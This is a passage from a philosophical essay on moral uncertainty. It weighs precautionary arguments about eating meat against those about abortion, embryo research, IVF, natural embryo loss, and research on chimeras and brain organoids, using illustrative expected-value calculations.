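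This is a fair criticism of Francione, whose standard of evidence is loose. It is weaker against Birch, who does not treat receptors and reflexes as enough evidence of sentience. Decapods weigh harm against other things they want, and Abbate cites nothing comparable in an eight-week fetus. Birch reads the evidence as showing that even the midbrain structures required by the most inclusive credible theories are not yet working at that stage. The RCOG's 2010 group also found that a fetus begins to withdraw from a needle only at about 18 weeks, although it moves and shows reflexes much earlier.

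Whether caution starts at eight weeks or after 12 affects many women. In England and Wales in the first half of 2022, 67 per cent of abortions took place in week seven or earlier and 93 per cent in week 12 or earlier. Caution from eight weeks would apply to about a third of abortions, and caution after 12 weeks to about 7 per cent. Abbate considers the earlier limit reasonable because it leaves a woman eight weeks to end an unwanted pregnancy before any conflict of rights. But clinics count from the last menstrual period, so a woman who has just missed a period is already counted as about four weeks pregnant. She would have a month at most to find out, decide and get an appointment.

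### Doubt about sentientism

Even if a fetus certainly felt nothing at nine weeks, this would show that it has no moral status only if sentience is necessary for moral status. That claim is part of sentientism, the view that all and only sentient beings have moral status. Several defenders of caution about animals rely on sentientism or lean towards it. *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* argues "on a sentientist basis" that a decent person pays attention to how fish and insects fare. Birch told 80,000 Hours that he is personally inclined towards sentientism.

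But sentientism is only one view of what gives a being rights. Daily Philosophy's *When Does a Fetus Have Rights?* compares it with views that base rights on the distinctive abilities of persons, or simply on being human. An early fetus lacks those abilities but is biologically human. The Deprivation Argument also conflicts with sentientism, because it appeals to the future the fetus stands to lose, whether or not the fetus can feel anything now. Birch regards belief in the sanctity of all human life, sentient or not, as reasonable. Someone who limits caution to beings that might be sentient is therefore cautious about which beings are sentient but confident that only sentience matters, which is also disputed.

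Richard Yetter Chappell's *Introducing 'Merely Normative' Risk* distinguishes factual doubt from moral doubt. Brain research can make us nearly certain that a fetus lacks a mature mind, but someone who accepts every finding could still be unsure whether killing a being with a minimal mind is as bad as killing an adult, because that is a moral question the research can't settle.

Suppose a woman is 80 per cent confident in sentientism and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a nine-week fetus is sentient. She also has a credence of 10 per cent in views that give the fetus full moral status even if it feels nothing. Her remaining 10 per cent is in views that give it none. Her credence that the fetus has moral status is then

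0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.108,

or about 11 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from her moral doubt, and proof that the fetus feels nothing would lower it only to 10 per cent. Whether 11 per cent is enough to call for caution depends on the break-even credence, which the invented figures for pregnancy put at 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent, depending on how bad the killing would be.

The total stays at about 11 per cent only if her moral doubt counts as much as a factual one. If it counts half as much, her 10 per cent becomes 5 and the total is just under 6 per cent. If it counts for nothing, she can act as if sentientism were true, and only the 1 per cent chance that the fetus is sentient remains.

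Chappell points out that full weight has bizarre implications. Someone might think that firing a gun out of the window has a 1 per cent chance of killing a person, and also have a 1 per cent credence that masturbation is as bad as killing. With full weight, this person should be indifferent between the two acts. One answer is that nobody should have as much as 1 per cent credence in the view about masturbation. A commenter on the post adds that strange factual beliefs cause the same problem. If a man thinks that each snap of his fingers has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone, it may be rational for him never to snap them, and the mistake is in his initial belief. These answers deal with absurd views, but the Deprivation Argument is not absurd, so they don't remove the doubt about fetuses.

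Giving moral doubt little weight also undermines the argument about meat, because Douglas's doubt about the pig is mostly moral too. If moral doubt had no weight at all, people would have reason for caution only about beings whose sentience is uncertain, such as fish and insects, and only if they already thought that sentience matters.

A convinced sentientist, who is sure that all and only sentient beings matter morally, can consistently give this reply. She needs caution only for fish, invertebrates and fetuses that might be sentient. But she is already sure that pigs matter, so she does not need an argument from doubt to give up pork. That argument is for people who are unsure whether animals matter, and many of them are unsure about sentientism as a whole. If they also think Marquis may well be right that abortion is wrong because it deprives the fetus of a valuable future, they still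 have their main reason for caution even if the fetus feels nothing.

Sentientism claims both that all sentient beings have moral status and that only sentient beings do, so Douglas could take a middle position by doubting the first claim while being sure of the second. He would then have a reason to spare the pig and almost none to object to an abortion at nine weeks. How sure he must be of the second claim again depends on the break-even credence. If it is 0.1 per cent, he has to be more than 99.9 per cent confident that a being without feelings cannot have full moral status, which is hard to justify given Moller's warnings about how easily people go wrong on such questions. If it is 20 per cent, he needs only a little over 80 per cent confidence, and someone who has thought hard about Marquis's argument and rejected it could reasonably be that confident.

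## The reply that abstaining is not morally safe

So far Douglas and the pregnant woman have each had one option that looked safe. Step 4 of the symmetry charge depends on this, since it assumes morality almost never requires anyone to eat meat and seldom requires an abortion. Moller thought no view forbids avoiding meat. Lockhart thought the argument from doubt would make much of the philosophical debate about abortion unnecessary in practice, because a woman could choose well without knowing who was right.

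In his 2019 article, MacAskill disputed the claim that abstaining is morally safe, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord developed the criticism in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that someone who is unsure about animals or fetuses should also be unsure about population, poverty and the environment, and that some views on those subjects imply that abstaining is the wrong choice.

The break-even formula can allow for this. Let *r* be a person's credence that abstaining is wrong and *V* the size of that wrong. Abstaining then scores −*C* − *rV*, and caution wins only when

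*p* > (*C* + *rV*)/*W*.

Suppose *r* is 5 per cent and the wrong of abstaining would be a tenth as bad as the killing. With the original invented numbers, both thresholds rise by half a percentage point, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent for the meal and from 20 to 20.5 per cent for the pregnancy. Someone who is 10 per cent confident that animals have moral status should still skip the meat. That verdict changes only if the view that abstaining is wrong is fairly plausible and the wrong would be fairly serious.

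### Animals that exist because people eat them

Demand for meat leads farmers to raise more animals. If those animals live well, it may be good that they exist. On the total view in population ethics, adding a being is good whenever its life contains more good than bad. On critical-level views, the good in its life must exceed the bad by more than a set amount, and adding a life that falls below that level is bad.

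A person who is unsure between these views can average them. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in the total view and 0.4 in a view that sets the critical level at 10 units of lifetime welfare. Her expected critical level is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Adding an animal whose life is worth 6 units then has an expected value of 2, and adding one whose life is worth 1 unit has an expected value of −3.

MacAskill and colleagues think cows, sheep, and humanely raised chickens and pigs appear to have moderately happy lives, which could be above this level. A total utilitarian, who thinks people should always produce the greatest sum of welfare, might then conclude that it is wrong not to buy beef. Someone else might find the total view implausible and feel strongly that she should not be complicit in killing, in which case she should still avoid buying beef.

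Harry's doubt about whether animals matter doesn't settle which of these people he should side with. If animals matter, there may be moral reasons both to spare a steer and to bring one into existence, and if they don't, there are neither. To decide, he has to compare how good it is to create a happy steer with how bad it is to kill one, an ethical question that the argument from doubt was supposed to let him avoid.

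Most people would give the killing more weight. Parents who conceived a child for its organs could not defend killing it at age ten on the grounds that it would otherwise never have lived. Some philosophers nevertheless think that people may eat animals that owe their existence to the meat trade, even if those animals have the same moral status as humans. *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?* (2025) reconstructs the best version of their argument and concludes that it is limited in important ways. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that eating such animals is permissible, whereas the reply that abstaining is not safe needs a view on which refusing to eat them is wrong. Few views other than total utilitarianism imply that. A total utilitarian would also have to ask whether buying beef is a good way to add welfare compared with other uses of the money and land.

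The argument applies to only part of the meat people buy. Farmers raise 27 per cent of the world's cattle and buffalo entirely on pasture, according to *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment*.

This reply gives almost no support to factory farming. If an animal's life is bad on the whole, bringing it into existence is another reason not to buy the meat. MacAskill and colleagues accept that, on almost any reasonable moral view, the argument from doubt is basically right about factory-farmed chicken. They add that what makes an animal's life worth living is partly a philosophical question, and that it is not wholly unreasonable to think even these chickens have lives worth living. On that assumption, a total utilitarian might have to eat them. So the argument still needs a premise about which views are more plausible, though not a demanding one,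 since a life barely worth living would still fall below the expected critical level of anyone who gives critical-level views some weight.

Measurements of suffering indicate which products this point affects most, but they cannot settle it. Faunalytics' *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (2026) ranks 97 animal products by days of suffering per serving. Chicken and eggs dominate the top of the list, with chicken luncheon meat highest at over nine days, while dairy products are consistently among the lowest. The ranking counts these days as bad, which someone who thinks the chickens' lives are worth living would deny.

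### What else the money could do

A restricted diet may also cost money that could have saved a human life. MacAskill and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that doing as much good as saving a life in a poor country cost about $3,200. A diet that costs an extra $1.53 a week adds up to about that much over forty years. Vegetarian food is often cheaper than meat, but they compare a vegetarian diet with eating whatever is cheapest, which would probably include meat now and then.

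This gives Harry a third option, which is to eat the cheapest food and give away the savings. If people have a strong duty to help the poor, that could be better than strict vegetarianism. But the duty would not justify ordering steak for its taste, since steak is seldom the cheapest dish on the menu. It also applies to everything else Harry buys. He could stay vegetarian and free up $1.53 a week to give by forgoing something that involves no killing, so the duty to give conflicts with vegetarianism only if he has already given away nearly everything he can spare.

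### Deaths in the fields

Growing crops also kills animals. In 2003, Steven Davis argued that people would kill fewer animals by eating plants and grass-fed cattle than by eating plants alone. He estimated that crop farming kills 15 field animals per hectare each year, assuming that a hectare holds 25 and that 60 per cent die. Michael Archer later put the figure for Australian grain at 100 mice per hectare, mostly killed by the poison farmers use during mouse plagues.

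Fischer and Lamey (2018), in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture*, averaged the two estimates and applied the result to the 127.5 million hectares of cropland that American farmers harvest. The total was over 7.3 billion deaths a year, not far below the roughly 9 billion chickens slaughtered for meat in the country. They argued that this figure is clearly too high.

Davis relied on two studies. One counted rats killed by a method of harvesting Hawaiian sugarcane that is no longer used. Davis overlooked that cane takes two years to grow, which halves the annual death rate. The other study tracked 33 mice with radio collars through a grain harvest. Seventeen died, but the combine harvester killed only one. Owls, weasels and other predators killed the rest. Farmers may share responsibility for those deaths, because the harvest removed the mice's cover.

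Mouse plagues affect at most about 2.3 per cent of Australia's grain land in a year, but Archer assumed that every hectare of grain in eastern Australia has one every four years. Fischer and Lamey reduce the average to 1.27 deaths per hectare. That is probably too low, because they take a figure that Archer had already averaged over four years and apply it only to land that has a plague. On Archer's assumptions, about 400 mice die on each affected hectare, which averages about 9 deaths per hectare across all grain land, still less than a tenth of his estimate.

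Nobody has a reliable total to replace the 7.3 billion. Fischer and Lamey found only three studies that documented deaths from farm machinery, and together these recorded at most 31 deaths. Other studies found that small mammals moved out of the fields at harvest, or that their numbers hardly changed. The total also depends on which animals one counts. A hectare of farmland may hold 200 million insects. If one in a hundred belongs to a species that might be sentient, each such species has a one in ten chance of being sentient, and pesticides kill a tenth of these insects, then the expected number of sentient insects killed is 20,000 per hectare, and mice barely affect the total.

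These deaths show that a vegetarian meal isn't harmless, but they are a poor reason to eat ordinary meat, because most farm animals eat crops. Even cattle raised on pasture eat about 1.1 kg of concentrated feed for every kilogram of beef, compared with 4 kg in industrial systems. *Animal Harms and Food Production* (Hampton, Hyndman and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 kinds of food production and found that all of them harm animals. Intensive animal farming that depends on crops, such as dairy, caused the widest range of harms, and gathering wild plants, mushrooms and seaweed caused the narrowest. The study counted kinds of harm but didn't measure how many animals suffer each one or how badly.

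*Food impacts on species extinction risks can vary* supports the same conclusion. It found that vegetarian diets increase the extinction risk from growing crops by 50 per cent and vegan diets by 10 per cent, but that both greatly reduce the total risk because they remove meat from cattle and other ruminants. This is only indirect evidence about deaths, since losing a species is not the same as killing individual animals.

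Animal deaths in crop fields might not even be bad on balance. Most field animals have many offspring, most of which soon starve, fall ill or get eaten. *Should vegans have children?* therefore suggests that a quick death during the harvest may spare an animal something worse, whereas factory farming creates animals that suffer. If that justified the deaths, however, it would also justify killing wild animals in many other circumstances. A vegetarian can reply more simply that people have to eat something, and a diet of plants probably does less harm than one that includes farmed meat.

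### Bobier's third diet

The argument from these deaths is strongest when vegetarianism is compared with eating unusual kinds of meat. In *Is a vegetarian diet morally safe?*, Bobier (2022) reconstructs what he calls the precautionary argument for vegetarianism. Like Matheson's case against meat, it starts from disagreement among philosophers and concludes that someone aware of this disagreement should become a vegetarian to avoid the risk of acting wrongly.

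Bobier objects that this leaves out a third diet, which combines plants with some unusual animal protein, such as roadkill, discarded meat, farmed oysters, insects or meat grown from cells. None of these requires anyone to kill an animal that is clearly sentient, and each such meal reduces the crops a person needs. If animals have high moral status, he says, the ordinary diet is a serious wrong, the vegetarian diet a less serious one, and the third diet perhaps the least serious.

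Bobier does not think the evidence establishes that last ranking. Nobody knows how many animals die in crop farming, and critics have objected to each of the unusual foods. Someone who eats insects believing they feel nothing, for example, may be wrong. Bobier therefore treats the vegetarian diet and the third diet as about equally risky at this stage, so a cautious person may choose either.

Bobier turns to plants to break the tie. Some biologists report that a mimosa stops folding its leaves after repeated harmless drops, and that pea seedlings learn to associate one stimulus with another. Bobier knows that critics could not replicate some of this work and that many biologists think consciousness requires a nervous system. But he argues that if disagreement about animals is a reason for caution, disagreement about plants is too. He suggests that plants may have moral status similar to that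 of insects. Since the third diet uses fewer plants, he concludes that a cautious person should adopt it where feasible.

The last step is weak. If plants matter about as much as insects, replacing some vegetables with insects gains nothing unless it greatly reduces the number of organisms killed, and Bobier cites an estimate that insect farming would kill about 130,000 insects per acre. His argument works better for roadkill and discarded meat, since those animals are already dead. But it requires caution about plants on much weaker evidence than Birch would accept for an animal, and a standard that low can lead someone to worry about trees and bricks, like the person in Guerrero's example.

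Bobier's main criticism is still correct. A cautious person has no particular reason to prefer strict vegetarianism to a diet of plants and the occasional roadkill or oyster. But Douglas killed a healthy pig, so his choice was not between those two diets. When no option is perfectly safe, caution requires comparing harms, and on Bobier's own ranking an ordinary diet of farmed meat is worse than either of those diets if animals have high moral status.

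### When continuing a pregnancy might be wrong

Isobel's safe option was to have the child and give it up for adoption. MacAskill and colleagues list several views on which doing so could be morally wrong.

On a critical-level view, having a child is bad if its life would fall below the critical level. This is a serious consideration when a child is likely to suffer terribly. But for most pregnancies to count as bad, the level would have to be so high that many planned births would be bad too. Averaging over possible critical levels, which favoured some beef, also tends to count against abortion, because a child who would probably live well is above the expected level. On the total view, the child's happiness is a reason to continue the pregnancy, though a weaker one if the woman would otherwise have another child later.

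Antinatalists hold that the bad in life outweighs the good, so it is almost always wrong to have a child. A woman who found this view as plausible as Marquis's would have strong reasons both for and against abortion. Few people give it that much credence, but even a small credence matters. If she gives it 5 per cent and assumes that, if it is true, having a child is as bad as killing a fetus with full moral status, her break-even credence rises from 20 to 25 per cent. That could change the verdict for a woman whose credence in the fetus's full moral status lies between those figures, but not for one who thinks there is an even chance.

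A more widely accepted reason is environmental. Another person will use energy and land and will probably eat animals, so someone worried about climate change or farming may think it wrong to add to the population. On person-affecting views, the child's future happiness is no reason to create it, so that happiness doesn't offset the damage. But most people who worry about the environment don't think that having one child is nearly as bad as killing a person, and the objection applies equally to couples who are trying to conceive. It is a better reason to use contraception than to risk a gravely wrong killing.

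A woman might also have duties to herself. Kant thought people have a duty to develop their talents, and a pregnancy at sixteen could end a girl's education. Moller counts such losses as harms to her, not as wrongs, but someone less sure of this should give duties to oneself some weight. These duties matter most when a pregnancy threatens the woman's life or would ruin it, but in those cases the burden *C* is already very high, so counting the same hardship again at full weight as a wrong would exaggerate it.

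A demanding duty to give to the poor might also require a woman to end a pregnancy, provided the fetus has no right to life, because pregnancy takes time and money that she could spend helping others. This is relevant only if she would spend them that way, and someone who accepts such a duty would have to give up many ordinary luxuries first. The duty can add to the case for abortion, but it is seldom likely to decide it.

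These views mean that both abortion and continuing a pregnancy carry some moral risk, though none of them makes abortion generally the safer choice for someone who has serious doubts about the fetus's moral status. How the risks compare depends on the woman's circumstances and on her credences in several theories, so MacAskill and colleagues conclude that taking moral uncertainty seriously may give ethicists more work.

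Views about population could lead some people to treat the two cases differently. An antinatalist has a reason against breeding farm animals and a reason in favour of abortion, while someone who holds the total view has a reason to eat happy cattle and a reason against abortion. A person who leans strongly towards antinatalism could therefore accept the argument about meat and reject the one about abortion. But most people who want to distinguish the cases would not accept antinatalism.

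### Two ways to treat animals as equals

Even if one option seems safe, Harry faces another problem. To add up the scores on different moral views, he must judge how large a wrong on one view is compared with a wrong on another, which is called an intertheoretic comparison. MacAskill and colleagues use a choice between chicken and vegetables to show how much depends on this comparison.

Suppose that under ordinary morality a unit of human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. Eating chicken gives Harry 0.01 units of welfare and reduces the chicken's welfare by 1 unit. Eating vegetables gives him 0.001 units and doesn't affect the chicken's welfare. If a unit of animal welfare is worth 1, the chicken dinner scores 0.01 × 10,000 − 1 = 99, and the vegetables score 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

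Harry also has some credence in the view that human and animal welfare count equally. He can get from ordinary morality to equality by raising the value of animal welfare to 10,000 or by lowering the value of human welfare to 1. If he raises the value for animals, chicken scores 100 − 10,000 = −9,900 and vegetables still score 10. If he lowers it for humans, chicken scores 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 and vegetables score 0.001.

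| View | Chicken | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morality | 99 | 10 |
| Equality, with animals raised | −9,900 | 10 |
| Equality, with humans lowered | −0.99 | 0.001 |

On ordinary morality, chicken is better by 89. On the first equality view, vegetables are better by 9,910. If *p* is Harry's credence in that view and he gives the rest to ordinary morality, he should eat vegetables when 9,910*p* > 89(1 − *p*), or

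*p* > 89/9,999, which is about 0.9 per cent.

On the second equality view, vegetables are better by only 0.991. The condition becomes 0.991*p* > 89(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 89/89.991, which is about 98.9 per cent.

The scores on the first equality view are exactly 10,000 times those on the second, so someone certain of either view would make the same choices, including refusing the chicken. The gap between 0.9 and 98.9 per cent comes entirely from the size of the equality view's scores relative to those of ordinary morality.

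MacAskill and colleagues think a person may have some credence in both versions, and that moral argument has to settle how much. The first version seems much easier to believe, because the second implies that hurting a person matters 10,000 times less than most people think. People who come to take animals seriously rarely conclude that torturing humans is almost trivial. Even a little credence in the first version can be enough to favour vegetables. Suppose Harry gives 90 per cent to ordinary morality, 9 per cent to the second version and only 1 per cent to the first. Chicken then scores about −10 and vegetables about 9. In his 2019 article, MacAskill finds it somewhat plausible that the version with higher stakes will usually decide the matter, but he worries that letting a very small credence in it override everything else would be fanatical.

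The same choice arises with a fetus. Someone might think killing a fetus is as wrong as killing an adult either because killing a fetus is much worse than most defenders of abortion believe, or because killing an adult is much less bad. Marquis clearly means the first, and hardly anyone would accept the second. So if Harry dismisses the risk to the chicken by scaling down the equality view, Isobel can dismiss the risk to the fetus in the same way. If he thinks scaling is unreasonable for animals, he needs a further reason to allow it for fetuses.

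## Embryo research and IVF

The burden of pregnancy is a strong reason for treating abortion differently from eating meat, but it doesn't apply to an embryo in a laboratory. In *Moral uncertainty and human embryo experimentation* (1994), Graham Oddie points out that embryo research need not involve a woman's rights over her own body. He adds that Thomson's violinist argument doesn't help defend it either, because Thomson accepted that her argument lets a woman detach a fetus but gives her no right to ensure its death, let alone to experiment on it.

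An embryo can't reach birth unless a woman carries it, but a cautious person may still think that no woman is obliged to do so. That reasoning doesn't justify destroying embryos in research or IVF (in vitro fertilisation), because leaving an embryo in a freezer, or never creating it, makes no demand on anyone's body. People who avoid eating pigs out of moral caution therefore need another reason to allow these practices. Convinced sentientists have one, because an early embryo feels nothing. Everyone else has to consider how likely it is that embryos matter and what destroying them achieves.

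### What happens to the embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises eggs in a dish, grows the embryos for up to a week and transfers one or more to the womb. Patients often have embryos left over, which they can store, discard or donate. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) cites an estimate that British patients donated over 108,000 embryos to research between 1990 and 2019, though only 675 in 2019. The Council's companion briefing cites a 2017 survey of 188 IVF patients, in which 58 per cent said they would rather give spare embryos to research than let the clinic discard them.

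British law forbids transferring a research embryo to a woman and requires scientists to destroy it when their work ends. Growing one for more than 14 days is a crime that carries up to ten years in prison. The Warnock Report, by a committee of inquiry, proposed this limit in 1984. At about 14 days a groove called the primitive streak appears, which many people take as the point when an embryo becomes a single individual. The committee considered this and the capacity to feel pain, but it did not think an embryo suddenly gains moral status on day 14.

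The limit restricted nobody at first, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. Two teams came close in 2016. On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a new limit of 30 days under strict conditions, citing the prospect of fewer miscarriages and more successful IVF. Britain's regulator of embryo research also favours an extension, and the Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Britain's legal limit is still 14 days.

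A longer limit would matter most to someone who takes the Deprivation Argument seriously. Before 14 days an embryo can still split into twins, which is one reason even Marquis does not give it full moral status. Between 14 and 30 days that reason largely disappears. A sentientist has no similar reason to object, because 30 days is well before the 12 weeks at which Birch begins to recommend caution.

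### Oddie's calculation

One of Oddie's examples is a sick pet monkey whose owner must choose between two drugs. One would cure it but leave it in some pain for life, and the other would kill it painlessly. The owner knows what each drug does, but not how much the monkey's death would matter. She thinks there is a 2/3 chance that killing it is like killing a human infant and a 1/3 chance that it is like killing a cockroach. Oddie's rule is to choose the option with the highest estimated value, which works the same way as expected choiceworthiness. If she follows this rule, she is morally justified even if her choice turns out to be wrong, provided her ignorance is not her own fault.

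He then applies the rule to experiments that kill embryos. Let *g* be the good an experiment would achieve, *l* the evil of a lethal experiment on a person who has not consented, and *p* one's credence that an embryo has the moral weight of a person. In the simplest version, an embryo has either that weight or none. Experimenting scores

*p*(*g* − *l*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *g* − *pl*,

and not experimenting scores 0, so the experiment is justified only when *g* > *pl*.

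If *p* is 1/2, the condition becomes 2*g* > *l*. Someone who would kill embryos for a leukaemia cure must then think that this cure, together with an equally valuable cure for AIDS, would justify lethal experiments on unwilling people, which hardly anyone believes.

An embryo might also matter less than a person but more than a few skin cells. Oddie therefore lets its moral weight be any number from 0 to 1 and replaces *p* with the average of the possible weights, counting each by its likelihood. If someone finds every weight equally likely, the average is 1/2 and the result is the same as before. Someone fairly confident that embryos matter little might arrive at 1/10. Killing embryos for some benefit would then be justified only if a benefit ten times as large would justify killing people.

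This is still less strict than a rule of always avoiding the worst possible outcome. Oddie accepts that there may be a very small chance that potatoes have the moral weight of persons, but he thinks it is far too small to be a reason to stop eating chips.

The number of lives that embryo research must save to be justified depends heavily on an embryo's estimated weight. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lethal experiment on one unwilling person would be justified only if it saved at least 1,000 lives. At a weight of 1/10, the research would have to save 100 lives per embryo, so a laboratory that uses 300 embryos a year would have to save 30,000 lives a year. At a weight of one in a million, the same laboratory would have to save about one life every three years.

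Treating every weight as equally likely is less neutral than it sounds, since it would also give a brick an average weight of 1/2. Someone might instead treat every order of magnitude from a millionth to 1 as equally likely. The average weight is then about 0.07, which is still high enough to make nearly all embryo research wrong on the numbers above.

A better objection concerns *l*. Lethal experiments on people are so terrible partly because the victims feel fear and pain and their refusal is treated with contempt, and an embryo can suffer none of this. Oddie defines the weight by comparing lethal experiments, so a person could have a credence of 10 per cent that killing an embryo is as bad as an ordinary killing and still give it a much lower weight.

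Many research embryos would otherwise be discarded, but Oddie rejects the general principle that researchers may experiment on an organism because it is going to die anyway, and nobody would apply that principle to dying patients. Besides, these embryos would be discarded partly because someone has decided not to store them or offer them to another couple.

### Żuradzki's objection to full protection

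The Vatican holds that the mere probability of killing a person justifies an absolute ban. In *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation* (2014), the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki reconstructs this as an argument in five steps:

1. We have to act without being sure of some entity's moral status.
2. There are reasons to destroy it, but they are not decisive.
3. If it belongs to a certain class, such as persons, it has full moral status.
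4. If it has full moral status, destroying it is seriously wrong and those reasons do not justify it. If it lacks that status, destroying it is not wrong.
5. So we should act as if it had full moral status, even if we do not believe that it does.

This argument would forbid taking stem cells from embryos four or five days old, which destroys them, and IVF as usually practised, which leaves spare embryos. Żuradzki also includes morning-after pills, on the disputed assumption that they destroy embryos. He points out that even countries that banned embryo research when he was writing, such as Poland, accepted the loss of embryos in IVF. The argument could also cover a single cell taken from an early embryo, because the cell might be able to grow into a second embryo.

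Older Catholic theology would have handled the doubt differently. It required the safer course when people were unsure about a fact, such as whether a hunter's target was a deer or a person. When they were unsure whether a moral rule applied, the dominant approach let them act on any probable opinion that the act was allowed. The theologian Carol Tauer argued that doubt about whether an embryo has a soul should be treated as doubt about a rule. But her own examples show the danger of the permissive approach, which the Church had used to accept slavery and the castration of boys for choirs.

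Żuradzki objects to step 4, which treats destroying an embryo as morally neutral if the embryo lacks full status. Supporters of embryo research believe that abandoning it could lead to thousands or even millions of deaths and would therefore be a grave wrong. To choose between the two views, an uncertain person would have to compare that wrong with the wrong of killing embryos, and Żuradzki thinks no standard outside the views allows that comparison. Lockhart had proposed treating the worst option on each view as equally bad. Żuradzki replies that killing large numbers of beings with the same moral status as adults would be among the worst things anyone could do, whereas even supporters of useful research would consider abandoning it a much smaller wrong.

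Żuradzki does accept caution when only one option carries a moral risk. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that killing an organism is morally neutral, but gives 1 per cent credence to its being wrong, should spare it. On this reasoning, it would be wrong to destroy embryos for fun. Żuradzki cites Peter Singer's similar argument that a pig should get the benefit of the doubt because a preference for a dish containing meat has little moral significance.

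This would let someone refuse pork and support embryo research, but the claim that the two wrongs cannot be compared is too strong. Most supporters of research agree with its opponents about how wrong it is to kill an adult and how good it is to cure a disease. They disagree about how much an embryo counts, and Oddie varies only that in his calculation. If no comparison were possible, even a trivial moral benefit would defeat caution. A utilitarian who counts the pleasure of eating pork as a small moral good could then dismiss doubts about the pig too. Defenders of caution about animals have good reason to reject this part of Żuradzki's argument, though he is right that they must count what research achieves.

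### Treatments and wanted children

Embryo research helped create IVF and led to the injection of sperm into eggs, now the most common treatment for male infertility. By July 2025, a British trial of a technique first tested on research embryos had produced eight children apparently free of the mitochondrial disease they might have inherited. Future benefits are less certain. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor calls the benefits of a 30-day limit "profoundly speculative" and recalls that scientists once promised cures from embryonic stem cells. A cautious person should therefore multiply *g* by the chance the research succeeds, whereas Oddie generously assumed it would.

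IVF can give couples a wanted child, and many have no other way to have one that is genetically theirs. If killing an embryo is estimated to matter 1/10 as much as killing a person, discarding five spare embryos counts as much as half a person's death, which is a serious harm even when weighed against something so important to the couple. They could ask the clinic to create fewer embryos, although that may reduce their chance of a child. But couples who conceive naturally lose embryos too. Żuradzki quotes an estimate that a mother of three will also have had about five miscarriages, most of them so early that she would never have known.

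### Embryos that die naturally

In *The scourge*, Ord (2008) imagines a new disease that kills a large part of humanity in every part of the world, then reveals that the victims are embryos. He estimates that 63 per cent of embryos die before birth, more than 200 million a year. If embryos have the same moral status as adults, he argues, this is one of the greatest problems of our time and we must do almost everything we can to prevent it. He expects most people to find that conclusion unbelievable and to give up the claim that embryos have this status.

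The number of embryos that die naturally is uncertain, but lower estimates make the problem smaller without removing it. In *The Scourges*, Miller (2023) prefers an estimate that 40 to 60 per cent of pregnancies end naturally before birth, which gives about 140 million deaths a year. Perhaps a third of miscarriages involve no identifiable embryo. Ord had written that saving even 5 per cent of the embryos would save more lives than a cure for cancer. On Miller's figure, 5 per cent would be 7 million, slightly below the 7.6 million annual cancer deaths that Ord used for comparison.

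A high death rate can't by itself show that embryos lack moral status. In some times and places half of all infants have died, and that didn't make them matter less. *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* quotes a 1983 committee that saw embryo loss as relevant and thought it unconvincing to claim absolute protection for "an organism with which nature itself is so prodigal".

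Ord's more serious charge is that opponents of abortion don't treat these deaths as a catastrophe. The usual reply is that failing to prevent a death differs from killing. Miller argues that the wrongness of killing depends little on how bad the death is for the victim, so a person may oppose killing embryos and still save a child rather than a tray of embryos from a burning laboratory. According to a critical post by Secular Pro-Life (2013), an anti-abortion group, Ord answers that if we had no duty to prevent natural deaths, we would have no duty to save a drowning child.

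A duty to rescue may be real but weaker than the duty not to kill, and it depends on what we can do. Blackshaw and Rodger (2019), in *The Problem of Spontaneous Abortion*, argue that most natural embryo losses result from chromosomal defects that nobody can yet prevent. Ord argues, however, that smoking, alcohol and poor nutrition are preventable causes, and that a cure for the rest would require research. The distinction between killing and letting die therefore explains why someone might put ending abortion first, but it doesn't justify indifference to miscarriage.

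Even someone with only a 10 per cent credence that embryos have full moral status should expect natural embryo loss to be as bad as 14 million deaths a year, nearly twice Ord's figure for cancer. Anyone who finds this absurd has some reason to lower that credence. But the blog post *Toby Ord’s The Scourge, Reviewed* observes that factory farming harms an immense number of animals while few people become vegan, and this hardly shows that animal suffering is unimportant. A vegetarian who does nothing about starving wild animals should be especially slow to infer from people's inaction that embryos don't matter.

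Natural loss also complicates the case against research, because studies of early development might save more embryos than they destroy. This argument will not persuade anyone who considers embryos persons, since we don't allow lethal experiments on some people to save a larger number of others. It is more persuasive to someone who thinks embryos have only a little value and that we may sacrifice some to save more.

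### Chimeras and brain organoids

Laboratories also make things that resemble embryos, animals or human brains without clearly being any of them. Some models grown from stem cells look much like parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. Using these models can spare embryos, though scientists still have to check them against real ones. As the models improve, they increasingly raise the same moral doubt as embryos do. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) discusses a framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed for this research.

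Brain organoids are clusters of human brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, and human-pig chimeras are pigs with some human cells. Żuradzki (2020), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, sets out what can go wrong with research on them:

| Decision | If the being has higher moral status | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the research | Serious harm to the being, along with the expected benefits (too little status) | Expected benefits and no harm |
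| Ban the research | No harm and no benefits | No harm and no benefits (too much status) |

Julian Savulescu and Julian Koplin recommend that we generally "err on the side of overestimating moral status" in chimeras. Żuradzki objects that such advice doesn't account for the opposite mistake, in which patients lose treatments to protect something that didn't need protection. He asks why even a very slight chance of underestimating moral status should decide the matter. The question is easy to answer for meat, because if we overestimate a pig's status, someone gives up a dish they like. For brain research, the answer depends on the probabilities and on what the research is likely to achieve.

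Limiting the research without banning it is often the best option, but Żuradzki leaves it aside. In a commentary printed after Żuradzki's, Birch and Heather Browning call for proportionate measures to protect organoids that might be sentient. They reject a proposal to add no rules for organoids less developed than a fetal brain at 20 weeks, because some scientists think a fetus might be sentient from 12 weeks.

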